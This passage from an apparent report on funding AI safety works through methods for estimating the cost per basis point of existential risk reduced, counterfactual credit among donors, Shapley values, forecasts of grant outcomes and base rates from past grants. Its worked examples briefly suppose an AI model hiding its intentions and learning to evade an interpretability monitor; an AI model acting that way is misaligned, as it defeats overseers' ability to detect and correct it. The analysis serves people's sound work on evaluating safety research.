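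Abramovitch and Chen did not want their ranking to cause large shifts in funding. It measures the average value of past spending, while a donor needs to know the value of the next dollar, and it leaves out a channel's future growth. They planned to cover podcasts, books and articles next and eventually to compare videos with research and policy work, but they had published no further rankings by April 2026. A donor choosing in 2025 between Bores and a video channel therefore had an estimate in dollars per basis point for Bores and one in minutes per dollar for the channel, with no published way to convert between them.

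## Turning research outputs into reduced AI risk

A research grant pays for a paper, a software tool or a policy proposal, which can reduce AI risk only if somebody uses it. The basic formula covers this step with a single factor, the risk reduced if the project succeeds, and there is less evidence for that factor than for any other. Funders have to guess its value, just as a donor comparing a video channel with a congressional campaign has to guess how much a minute of viewing reduces the risk.

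Some evaluators doubt that anyone can estimate how much a single project reduces risk. SoGive's *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* collected guesses at what a basis point of risk reduction should cost, but acknowledged that outside evaluators have no clearly reliable way to estimate how much risk one project has removed. It suggested applying these costs to whole categories instead, such as all work on AI risk in Europe. Grilo (2024) complained in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* that, as far as Grilo knows, estimates of reduced extinction risk are "always directly guessed".

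Modellers mostly accept that, but they think a funder can guess better by splitting the question into steps or starting from a quantity that is easier to picture.

### Building up from one project

The bottom-up route follows a project from the research to the catastrophe it might prevent. For technical research, four things have to go right:

1. The agenda is sound, meaning that the problem has a solution of the kind the researcher is looking for.
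2. The researcher finds it.
3. A developer adopts it. This has to be the developer whose system would otherwise cause the catastrophe, and it has to act in time.
4. Adoption matters, because things would otherwise have gone wrong and the new method stops them.

Take an invented interpretability grant. A researcher asks for $150,000 to spend a year building a tool that reads an AI model's internal activity and detects when the model is hiding its intentions. The funder makes five guesses, splitting the last step in two:

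| Step | Guess |
|---|---|
| Hidden intentions leave a readable trace inside the model | 30% |
| The researcher builds a tool that reads it | 5% |
| The developer that matters uses the tool in time | 20% |
| Without the tool, AI would cause an existential catastrophe | 10% |
| The tool prevents that catastrophe | 1% |

The first three numbers give a 0.3% chance that a developer adopts a working tool. The last two imply that an adopted tool would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points. The expected reduction is 0.003 × 10 = 0.03 basis points, so the grant costs $5 million per basis point, assuming that nobody else would have built the tool. That is slightly less than the $5.4 million per basis point at which Sempere thinks funders should give eagerly.

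The fourth number has to be the risk in worlds where the developer adopts the tool, which are probably safer than average. Suppose the leading developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer has a 35% chance of adopting the tool and a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe without it. For a careless one, the figures are 5% and 16%. The average chance of adoption is still 20% and the average risk is still 10%, but the risk among developers that adopt is only 5.5%. The cost rises to about $9 million per basis point because careful developers, whose risk is already lower, are more likely to adopt the tool.

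The 1% estimate is less reliable, because an adopted tool could fail if the AI learns to evade it or managers ignore the warning, and it could be redundant if another safeguard would have caught the problem. An estimate of 0.1% gives $50 million per basis point in the original version, while 10% gives $500,000, and it would be hard to prove either estimate wrong.

Similarly, a policy reduces AI risk only if a legislature passes it, officials enforce it, and companies comply even when compliance is expensive. Neyman used a chain of steps like this to estimate that a Bores win would cut existential risk by 1 in 5,000.

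### Dividing up the whole field

The top-down approach divides the field's total achievements by their total cost. Sempere's model of the AI safety community in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* uses this approach. Its weakest input is the guess that the community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.

Sempere chose the 2% by ruling out higher figures. He thought the true figure was definitely below 5%, and settled on 2% as a reasonable upper limit. The headcount is based on slightly more evidence. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that 100 to 800 people worked full-time on AI safety, and Sempere raised the range because the field had grown and because some research helps with safety without being labelled as safety research.

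The middle values for headcount, yearly cost and career length imply that the field has cost about $800 million. The model divides the field's cost by the risk reduced, and its mean of $94 billion per basis point is far above its median of $26.7 million because the risk reduced is sometimes close to zero. Sempere's results match a beta distribution for the risk reduced, and a beta distribution fitted to a range as lopsided as 0.01% to 2% is densest right next to zero. A few draws therefore combine a cost of around $800 million with almost no risk reduction, which makes the cost per basis point enormous. The true mean is infinite. The simulation gave $94 billion only because it used a finite number of draws, and another run could give a very different figure. The standard deviation is about $70 trillion, or 750 times the mean, which suggests that a handful of draws supplied most of the sum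 behind the mean.

A lognormal distribution with the same range makes the mean finite:

| Result, per basis point | Beta | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $27 million | about $57 million |
| Mean cost | $94 billion | about $400 million |
| Cost at the average effect per dollar | $7 million | about $8 million |

The bottom row, which a funder should use, hardly depends on the choice of distribution, but it does depend on the 2%. If Sempere had stopped at 0.2%, the lognormal version would give about $64 million. Although a whole field's achievement is easier to picture than one researcher's, it is no easier to check.

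### The average researcher and the next one

Top-down models estimate the value of the average researcher, but a grant pays for an additional one. An earlier model, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered, and divided this by the number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would, since the first researchers pick the most promising problems. They suggested assuming instead that each doubling of the field's total effort so far removes a fixed amount of risk.

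Under this assumption, if total effort has doubled *n* times and each doubling removed *r* basis points, the field has removed *n* × *r* basis points. Adding 1% to total effort is 1/69 of a doubling, so it removes about *r*/69. At the average rate, it would have removed *n* × *r*/100. The additional work therefore removes about 1.44/*n* times as much risk as the average rate implies. After ten doublings, this correction is about a seventh, which raises Sempere's figure from $7 million to about $50 million per basis point. Neyman's comparison between Bores and the standard AI safety charities implied about the same cost.

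Sempere thinks a good grant can do at least as well as the average. His example is MATS, a programme that matches new safety researchers with experienced mentors. It selects participants carefully, and he suspects most of the field's impact comes from a few outstanding people. That may be right, but if the field has doubled ten times, MATS researchers would have to be about seven times as productive as average just to offset the diminishing returns.

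Evaluators have trouble correcting for diminishing returns even where they can count the results, as with campaigns to free hens from cages. *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*, by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, drew a question about how the group had valued these campaigns. A researcher explained that one of the two underlying estimates measured past averages, so the team had cut it by 70%, a figure the researcher called a rough guess.

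### Rethink Priorities' default projects

Rethink Priorities (2023) built a model that compares AI safety, global health and farm animal welfare on one scale. For a project on existential risk, the model first draws at random whether the project has any effect, and whether that effect is good or bad. It then adjusts the risk over the next few decades and counts the years of human life gained or lost, by default up to the year 3023.

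The default AI "megaproject" costs at least $8 billion and has a 3% chance of success. A small AI project cuts absolute risk by 0.01 to 0.55 basis points, which includes the invented interpretability grant's 0.03. One reader thought both defaults were too pessimistic and that $8 billion should give a better chance of success. The team replied that the technical problem might be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or so easy that the money wasn't needed. Even if the difficulty fell between these extremes, getting developers to adopt a solution looked extremely daunting to the team. The same reasoning applies to small grants, since research helps only if the problem wouldn't be solved without it and isn't too hard for it to solve.

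This is the megaproject whose cost Sempere misconverted to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. The original figure comes from a comment by Rethink Priorities staff, who explained that after several further multipliers, the 3% chance of success becomes "about 0.6% reduction in existential risk over the next century" for $8 billion to $20 billion. Sempere's figure would be right only if $8 billion removed 5,000 basis points, or 50 percentage points, of risk.

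It is unclear from the comment whether the 0.6% is an absolute reduction in risk or a share of the existing risk. If it is absolute, each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million. If it is a share, and the existing risk is 10%, the megaproject removes only six basis points, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion each. Even the lowest of these figures, $133 million, is about 25 times Sempere's threshold for eager giving, and the highest, $3.3 billion, is above the $3 billion at which he would reject a project outright.

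These figures are unreliable, and the team advised users to put "very little trust" in them. It had meant to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but had trouble getting people to agree on the values. This is some of the better evidence for the sceptics' view, since the team were specialists who wanted to produce such numbers.

The model also gave unstable results when the team let it count a very long future. With 150,000 draws, the estimate of a project's average value changed sign from run to run, and it took billions of draws to stabilize. Much of that noise comes from valuing the distant future, which a funder comparing two AI grants doesn't have to do. The funder can instead multiply the probabilities directly and compare the grants by how many basis points of risk each one removes.

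### Stopping at an intermediate unit

A funder can also compare grants using an intermediate unit, without converting it into reduced risk. Sempere suggests counting research papers, research insights, policy engagement or mentoring, each adjusted for quality. The Center for AI Safety's quality-adjusted research years are another example. The unit must be roughly proportional to the final benefit. The funder then needs an exchange rate only when grants measured in different units compete for the same money.

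Suppose a funder counts safety tools that a leading developer adopts. The hypothetical interpretability grant costs $150,000 and has a 0.3% chance of producing one, which is $50 million per adopted tool. A second applicant wants $300,000 to build a test for dangerous capabilities that has a 2% chance of adoption, which is $15 million per adopted tool. If the two tools would be about equally useful, the funder can conclude that the second grant is better without estimating the risk of catastrophe.

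Then a think tank asks for $200,000 to work on a safety law and expects to raise the chance of its passing by half a percentage point. That is $40 million per expected law, so the grant is the better purchase if the law is worth more than 40 ÷ 15, or about 2.7, adopted tools. The funder only needs to know whether that value is above or below 2.7. If colleagues' guesses run from 5 to 50, the funder can make the grant without settling on a number. If the guesses run from 0.5 to 5, the decision depends on the number, and it is worth spending time on a better estimate.

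Counting adopted tools works only if the tools are about equally useful. A tool that catches a scheming AI and one that saves engineers an hour a week both count as one adopted tool. Weighting the tools by quality fixes this, but the evaluator then has to guess again how much each tool reduces risk. The evaluator also can't use an intermediate unit to tell whether the best available grant is worth making, or whether the money should go to malaria nets instead.

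Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026 to divide donations among other funds, including Longview Philanthropy's fund for AI safety. Its first round distributed more than $700,000. The team postpones some of the conversion by first estimating each fund's results in units that suit that fund's work, such as years of chicken suffering averted, and applying exchange rates afterwards. A donor with different views about chickens can then change the rate without rebuilding the estimates.

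For AI safety, this postpones less than it seems to, because the unit for funds that work on catastrophic risks is expected years of life saved. The team therefore has to guess how much the work reduces the risk before it has any units to exchange. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists that guess among the model's uncertain assumptions, and Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that the choice of inputs can significantly change the share of money going to catastrophic risks. Partly because it lacks the staff to assess many individual projects, the team also evaluates whole funds instead of single grants, which is close to what SoGive recommended.

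### What developers adopt

Adoption is probably the step in the bottom-up chain where new evidence would help most, because people can find out whether a company uses a tool but can't observe the catastrophes it prevented.

Research outputs do sometimes seem to be adopted. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy grantmaker lukeprog lists examples of concrete progress on the worst risks from AI, including companies' safety policies, the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, export controls on chips and some lines of technical research. The grantmaker credits dozens of people who worked on these for years, mostly behind the scenes. A funder cannot get an adoption rate from this list because it leaves out unsuccessful projects. But the number of people involved suggests that a model of one grant should give that grant only a small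 part of the credit for any success.

Developers also do much of the research themselves. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists teams at Google DeepMind working on interpretability, supervising advanced AI systems and resisting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Under OpenAI, it includes a paper on training models to reason about safety and a pilot alignment-testing exercise with Anthropic. A method from an in-house team has a shorter path into a product than one from a grantee, so the 20% in the invented example may be too high for an outsider. But the review lists research, and the companies may not use all of it in the systems they release.

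A more useful study would start with all the technical projects that a funder supported in a given year, including the failures. Two or three years later, researchers would search AI developers' published safety reports for each project's results, and ask the developers' staff about any results the reports didn't mention. This would give adoption rates for different kinds of work, although companies might not disclose everything they use or drop.

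Even perfect data on adoption would leave the cost per basis point very uncertain. Suppose the 90% range spans a factor of 30 for the chance of adoption, 100 for the chance that an adopted tool prevents a catastrophe, and 10 for everything else. If the errors are independent, the range for the final cost spans a factor of about 480. Knowing the chance of adoption exactly would reduce that factor to about 170.

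The data would be more useful for comparing similar grants. If two grants fund tools meant to catch the same kind of failure, a funder would make the same guesses for both about how likely the failure is and how much an adopted tool would help, so those guesses cancel. The comparison then depends mostly on which researcher is more likely to finish and whose tool developers are more likely to use, and the funder can learn about both from past grants.

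## How much of the result the grant itself causes

A grant can pay for a safety tool that every developer adopts and still cause almost none of the benefit, if the researcher would have built the tool without it. The counterfactual share in the basic formula allows for this, but it combines three questions: whether the project would have happened with no donor, whether another donor would have paid if not, and what that other donor will do with the money instead.

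Alex Turner's grant, for example, bought extra hours for research he had already begun, and he would probably have done some of the work anyway. (For a training programme, a modeller also has to ask what the trainees would otherwise have done.) The other two questions are about donors, and a formula can combine all three:

*counterfactual share = (1 − a) × [(1 − p) + p × f]*

Here *a* is the chance that the project goes ahead with no donor, and *p* is the chance that another donor would pay if the project needs one. The last term, *f*, is the good that the other donor does elsewhere with the money this grant frees up, as a fraction of the good the project does.

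If a project cannot start without a donor, *a* is zero. Suppose there is a 60% chance that another donor would otherwise fund it, and that this donor's money would do half as much good elsewhere. The grant is then worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the project's value. If there is also a 25% chance that the researcher would do the work unpaid, the share falls to 0.75 × 70%, or 52.5%.

The hypothetical $100,000 grant had a 50% share of the result because there was an even chance that another donor would have funded the project. That share is right only if the money the other donor saves does no good. If that money does half as much good as the project, the grant's share is 75%, and the cost falls from $100 million to about $67 million per basis point.

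| Chance that another donor pays | Freed money does no good | Half as much good | 90% as much good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 40% | 70% | 94% |
| 90% | 10% | 55% | 91% |

When another donor is almost certain to pay, the share depends mostly on how well that donor would use the money. A funder loses little by displacing a donor with equally good judgement, but freed money can also do harm. Schmidt Sciences, for example, funds AI safety research, but *AI safety funder bulletin* describes its wider AI portfolio as more focused on beneficial AI and on making AI more capable. If the funder thinks the freed money would do a fifth as much harm as the project does good, the 70% in the first example becomes 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 28%.

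A project's impact also depends on whose money it attracts, because donors differ in what they would otherwise fund. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* compares two hypothetical cases. In the first, someone persuades a foundation to move $1 million from something useless to a project that does 10 units of good per dollar. In the second, an excellent donor moves $1 million from a project that does 40 units per dollar to one that does 50. Each move adds 10 million units of good, even though the donor's new project is five times as cost-effective as the foundation's.

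### Guessing what other donors would do

GiveWell has put numbers on these questions for years. In *The fungibility question*, it estimates the chance that one of two large malaria funders would pay in its place to give children preventive malaria drugs. The chance is 20% in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65% in Togo. GiveWell thinks money freed at the Global Fund, one of those funders, would do 14% as much good as the drugs. If the same is true of both funders, the grant itself causes 83% of the good in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. GiveWell estimates that the drugs do about 30 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times as much in Togo. With Togo's share, Sokoto's 30 would fall to about 16, so the difference in shares explains more than half of the gap.

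When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a GiveWell employee called them "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked how often other funders paid for programmes it had turned down. AI safety funders could similarly check which of the applications they narrowly rejected two years ago got money elsewhere, and which went ahead without it. This would give them base rates for *p* and *a*. For the grants they approved, *p* is probably somewhat higher than this base rate, since stronger applications appeal to more donors.

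Even with good data, it is easy to misjudge what would have happened without a grant. GiveWell used to assume that 5–10% of young children would have mosquito nets without the campaigns it funds. After looking at household surveys and talking to experts, it raised the figure to 25–30%, which lowered its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20–25%, according to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*. The correction changed no grant decisions. GiveWell rated its progress on studying how its grants affect other funders at 5 out of 10, although it had commissioned a $197,000 outside review of the subject.

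In AI safety, *p* is probably rising because there is more money. The funder bulletin forecasts that Longview Philanthropy will go from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. But another donor can step in only if its staff have time to evaluate the project, and Coefficient Giving's staff often don't.

Some projects also need a particular kind of donor. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that conservative policy groups benefit from identifiably conservative funders, and groups working on European policy from European ones. Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also passes over some projects that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures'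 marginal AI safety grants. If so, a dollar freed at Good Ventures would do 20–50% as much good as a dollar given to those opportunities. Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors when it published the 2-to-5-times estimate, and it showed no calculation for it.

### When a grant attracts other money

A grant can also bring in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want most of their funding to come from other sources, so a dollar from an outside donor can allow Good Ventures to add about a dollar. If Good Ventures' dollar would have done half as much good elsewhere, the outside donor causes 1 + (1 − 0.5), or 150%, of the good that one dollar does at the grantee. The figure falls to 110% if Good Ventures' dollar would have done 90% as much good elsewhere.

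GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) works through an invented case. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have used its money to save 250. GiveWell has used three methods for such cases:

- Until 2013, it counted everyone's costs equally, which gives $10,000 ÷ 1,000, or $10 per life.
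- From 2014 to 2016, it discounted some costs to other parties. A 50% discount on the government's costs gives $7,500 ÷ 1,000, or $7.50 per life.
- Since late 2017, it has counted only the charity's costs and subtracted the good that the government's money would have done. This gives $5,000 ÷ 750, or about $6.67 per life.

The third method is the right one for a donor deciding whether to support the charity, because it compares what happens with the donation to what would happen without it. But it requires estimating what the government would have done, which GiveWell admits involves more guesswork than most of its analysis.

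### Donations that displace one another

Donors often ask Stein-Perlman which of his team's recommendations is the most cost-effective. In *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*, he argues that this is mostly the wrong question. If his team does its job, it will get any opportunity well above its bar fully funded, whether or not a particular donor gives. An extra donation to the best project then frees someone else's money for the next one, and so on until the money reaches a project just at the bar.

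The formula gives the same answer. If a project is worth five times the bar and the team would certainly have filled its funding gap anyway, then *p* is 1 and *f* is one fifth. The donor's share is 20% of five times the bar, so the donation does exactly as much good as one at the bar. This doesn't contradict Stein-Perlman's argument that a grantmaker creates a lot of value by finding a project worth ten times the bar, because nobody would have funded that project without the grantmaker.

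He gives several exceptions. When the law limits each person's donation to $7,000, as it did for Alex Bores's campaign, the team may run out of donors before it has raised enough, so each new donor adds more than the bar. A project can also be so urgent, sensitive or strange that the team isn't sure it can find the money. And tax rules or a donor's identity can make one person a better fit than another. He therefore suggests that many donors should keep some money in reserve for these cases.

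The argument depends on the team stopping when a project has enough. One small donor replied that, late on the first day of a campaign's fundraising, somebody connected with the team had encouraged them to press another person to give. The team's contact already knew that the fundraising had gone extremely well and that another donation would do much less good, but told the donor only afterwards. A member of the team answered that almost all of its fundraisers have a target. An outside donor usually can't see how close a project is to its target, so believing that "it all evens out" takes a good deal of trust.

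### Two donors who are both necessary

Counterfactual estimates can add up to more than the total good done. In the pill example, the charity can claim 750 lives. The government can claim all 1,000, because without its money nobody would have received the pills. The two claims add up to 1,750 lives, but the programme saved 1,000.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example in which this double counting leads to a worse decision. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. Each counts the joint project as an impact of 15, because it would not happen without both contributions. Since 15 is more than 10, both prefer the joint project, and the total good done is 15 units instead of 20.

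Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoid double counting because they always add up to the total. To calculate them, imagine that the participants join one at a time, and record how much each adds on joining. Then average over every possible order. Two donors can join in two orders:

- If Alice joins first, she adds 0 and Bob adds 15.
- If Bob joins first, he adds 0 and Alice adds 15.

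Each donor's average is 7.5, which is less than 10, so both fund their separate projects and the world gets 20 units. In the pill example, the same method attributes 375 lives to the charity and 625 to the government.

Shapley values also correct counterfactual estimates that give too little credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero, although somebody had to invent it. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Two funders are in a similar position if each would have paid for the whole project without the other.

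The Shapley value can mislead a donor deciding where to give, so *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes too far in calling it the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 into a joint project and can't get it back. If Alice joins him, the world gets 15 units. If she funds her own project instead, the world gets 10 and Bob's money achieves nothing. She should join, because the ordinary counterfactual comparison is 15 against 10. If she instead compared her Shapley value of 7.5 with 10, she would wrongly fund her own project.

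A donor should use counterfactual impact when the other donors have committed their money or won't react. If they are still deciding and everyone can talk, it is simpler to treat the group as one donor and choose the plan that does the most good with the combined budget. Shapley values are useful when donors can't coordinate directly but expect each other to follow the same rule. They are also useful after a success, when several funders want to report their impact without claiming the same result twice.

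Shapley values also have a practical weakness, because they depend on how the modeller counts the participants. In another of Sempere's invented examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten necessary agencies, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, at $2.20 each, even though the reminders are equally effective.

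For an AI safety grant, the modeller would have to decide whether to count the researcher, the mentor, the funder and the developer as separate participants. The hypothetical interpretability grant's value already includes a 20% chance that the developer adopts the tool. Halving that value to give the developer some credit could make the grant look worse than one that needs no partner, even if the interpretability grant does more good per dollar.

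Donors become jointly necessary when a project needs a minimum sum. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity assessments often wrongly assume that benefits rise smoothly with donations. An organisation that needs $200,000 for each new employee gains little from $10,000 unless that completes the sum for a hire. If the donor has no idea how much others will give, the $10,000 has about a 1 in 20 chance of doing so, and on average it still buys a twentieth of an employee. If the donor knows that the organisation is $150,000 short and has no other funding prospects, the donation buys almost nothing.

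### Forecasting what a donation changes

In August 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tried to estimate the effect of donations directly. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals that were open on July 31, 2026 and asked for between $50,000 and $2.9 million each. For each proposal, the company chose an outcome that would show outsiders using or supporting the work by the end of 2028. ControlAI's, for example, was 250 parliamentarians listed on its campaign statements. The AI forecaster then estimated the probability of the outcome if the donor gave nothing, part of the money or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. The author works for FutureSearch, so the exercise also advertises its product.

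An ordinary forecast of a project's chance of success if funded would mislead a donor. Donors choose projects that look promising, so funded projects would tend to do better even if the money made no difference. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an extreme case. Claude Opus 5 estimated a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion if the US paused the training of advanced AI by law, and an 8% chance if it did not. The higher estimate was based on the reasoning that Congress would pass such a law only after a severe shock, and that a world with such a shock is more dangerous, not on an expectation that the pause itself would cause disasters.

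FutureSearch tries to avoid this by telling its forecaster to act as an adviser to someone about to decide. The forecaster treats each option as a separate hypothetical and includes other people's reactions, such as funders following a public donation. FutureSearch says this method works when a specific person is deciding soon, supplies the context and can't easily reverse the decision, but admits it has no general solution. Its own exercise only partly met these conditions because it gave the forecaster no facts about the donor, as *Forecast a Decision* notes.

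The forecast for no donation already allows for other donors stepping in. The difference between it and the forecast for full funding therefore covers the first two questions in the counterfactual share, and multiplying that difference by *1 − p* would subtract the other donors' effect twice. The difference doesn't cover the third question, what those donors would do with their freed money. This matters for Timaeus, a research group that has merged into a larger, well-funded nonprofit. FutureSearch expected $589,000 to raise the group's chance of success by only three percentage points, but any money this freed elsewhere could still do some good.

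Dividing the amount requested by the points gained produces a very different ranking:

| Proposal | Amount requested | Chance with nothing → full amount | Points gained | Dollars per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% → 70% | 31 | $32,000 |
| Evitable | $1.49 million | 57% → 83% | 26 | $57,000 |
| Abram Demski's research | $144,000 | 22% → 33% | 11 | $13,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% → 26% | 10 | $5,000 |
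| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% → 21% | 9 | $322,000 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% → 49% | 3 | $196,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% → 81% | 3 | $57,000 |

ControlAI ranks first of the 18 by points gained and sixth by dollars per point. AI Safety Camp rises from a tie for twelfth to first, and Evitable, which campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, falls from second to thirteenth. In the partial donations, the first dollars often add more points than later ones. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points at about $17,000 each, while the remaining $750,000 adds 16 at about $47,000 each.

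Neither ranking measures value, because a point means something different in each row. AI Safety Camp succeeds if recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its projects. The camp is the better use of money, up to the $50,000 it can absorb, unless 250 parliamentary supporters are worth at least six and a half times as much as two adopted projects. The gain also depends on the target FutureSearch set. FutureSearch estimated that ControlAI already had 120 to 130 qualifying supporters, so ControlAI would probably have reached a target of 150 without the donation, and the gain would have been much smaller.

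The smallest gains are also sensitive to rounding. Timaeus's three-point gain could have been between two and four points before rounding, which puts the cost between about $147,000 and $295,000 per point. Larger errors are possible. When FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to an ordinary Claude agent, it put ControlAI's chance without a donation at 55%, compared with the FutureSearch forecaster's 39%. For a project to verify AI training, it gave 28%, compared with 11%. FutureSearch thought Claude had accepted ControlAI's own figures too readily, but Claude had also found favourable evidence about the other project that the forecaster had missed. These disagreements are at least as large as the gains forecast for 11 of the 18 proposals. Some of the error may cancel out when the gain is calculated, because a mistake about a project's prospects affects the forecasts for every level of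 funding.

None of the forecasts has resolved yet. When they do, each project will have received only one amount of money, so nobody will see what would have happened with a different amount. FutureSearch reports that its forecaster has beaten leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but that doesn't show it can estimate the effect of a donation. A lottery that funded some proposals and not others could test this. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of about 14 points, the lottery would need roughly 180 proposals in each group.

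Forecasters could test their assumptions about other donors much sooner. FutureSearch's *Decision* explains that users can tell the tool to assume that no other funder replaces a declined grant. Running each proposal with and without that assumption would show how much the no-donation forecast depends on other donors. The forecaster could also predict how much each project will raise from other donors, and the projects' accounts would show within a year or two whether the prediction was right.

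## How often funded research projects succeed

FutureSearch's 18 proposals have until the end of 2028 to reach their targets, but many older research grants have already ended. Their results can help estimate the probability of success, the first factor in the basic formula. For the invented $100,000 grant, that probability was 20%, which was not based on evidence. A modeller can do better by starting from the base rate, which is how often projects of the same kind have succeeded, and then adjusting for what is unusual about the applicant.

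The order matters because, as Karnofsky warned, people tend to forget obstacles when they estimate a project's chances step by step. A base rate already includes past failures, even those caused by obstacles nobody would have thought of.

Choosing the comparison group is harder. A modeller could compare the hypothetical interpretability researcher with everyone a fund has supported, with individual researchers, or only with individual interpretability researchers. Members of narrower groups are more alike, but the groups quickly become very small. Of the 21 grants that EA Funds lists for April 2019, only about seven paid one person to do research. The rest went to recipients such as workshops, a video channel and established organisations. If four of those seven succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be between 29% and 81%. A reasonable compromise is to take the starting rate from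 a broad group and adjust it for differences that have mattered in the past, such as experience.

### Sempere's review of 23 grants

The closest comparison group for speculative AI safety grants is the one in Sempere's 2021 review of the Long-Term Future Fund. It covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and mostly did not contact the grantees. He was aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 into five classes:

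| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The success rate depends on whether one counts the six grants with unknown outcomes. Eleven grants did at least as well as expected, which is 48% of all 23 grants and 65% of the 17 whose outcomes Sempere could find. Those 11 received about 40% of the money. This share is lower than 48% mainly because the grants with unknown outcomes were large, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the others.

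Using 65% for all the grants assumes that the six unknown ones succeeded as often as the rest, while using 48% assumes that they all failed. If all six had succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but when he followed up on some grants he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He summarized the results as "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than his counts imply unless the six unknown grants and the five omitted ones all failed, which would make the rate 39%.

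He found the result disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought instead that so many successes showed the fund was too cautious. The number alone can't settle this, since it doesn't measure how valuable the successes were.

Other people also can't check most of the classifications. Sempere shared his grant-by-grant notes with some of the fund's managers but published only two examples, because he didn't want to embarrass people who had taken a worthwhile risk and failed.

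His most useful finding for a modeller is that grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed seem to have done significantly better. He gives no counts, so any estimate of the size of the effect is a guess.

### From counts to a prior

A modeller can turn Sempere's counts into a prior, which is a probability distribution for the success rate before considering a particular applicant. In the simplest method, the modeller first treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, this becomes a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1, and its mean is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2).

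- Leaving out the unknown outcomes gives 11 successes and 6 failures. The mean is 12 ÷ 19, or 63%, with a 90% range from 45% to 80%.
- Counting the unknown outcomes as failures gives 11 successes and 12 failures. The mean is 12 ÷ 25, or 48%, with a 90% range from 32% to 64%.

Grants with unknown outcomes can also be split between successes and failures. If two of the six such grants succeeded, the success rate is 14 of 25 grants, or 56%.

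An applicant's experience, or lack of it, then raises or lowers the estimate. Suppose 60% of the successful grantees had done similar work before, but only 30% of the unsuccessful ones had. Experience is twice as common among the successes, so it doubles the odds of success. A 48% chance of success is odds of 12 to 13, and doubling them gives 24 to 13, or 65%. For an applicant without experience, the same assumptions give 35%.

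If the applicant has a record of similar projects, the modeller can use the results directly. Suppose an applicant has completed three, all successfully. Those successes are weak evidence about how well the average grantee does, which the 23 grants measure, but much stronger evidence about this applicant. Adding them to the 11 successes gives 15 ÷ 28, or 54%, but this gives the applicant's own record too little weight because it treats the applicant as interchangeable with the other grantees.

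A better method is to treat the group average as equivalent to a chosen number of the applicant's own projects. If that number is four, the 48% average counts as 1.92 successes in four attempts, and adding the applicant's three real successes raises the estimate to 4.92 ÷ 7, or 70%. Choosing four implies that grantees' individual success rates typically differ from the average by about 22 percentage points. Sempere's counts can't confirm that, because few people appear more than once. Doubling the odds for experience and then adding the three projects would count largely the same evidence twice. The three successes may also overstate the applicant's record, because applicants tend to leave failures off their CVs.

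Using 48% as the invented grant's chance of success would lower its cost per basis point from $100 million to about $42 million. But Sempere counted a grant as successful if it did roughly what it set out to do, so the modeller would also have to lower the estimate of 0.01 basis points per success to match that looser definition.

### Evidence from the European Research Council

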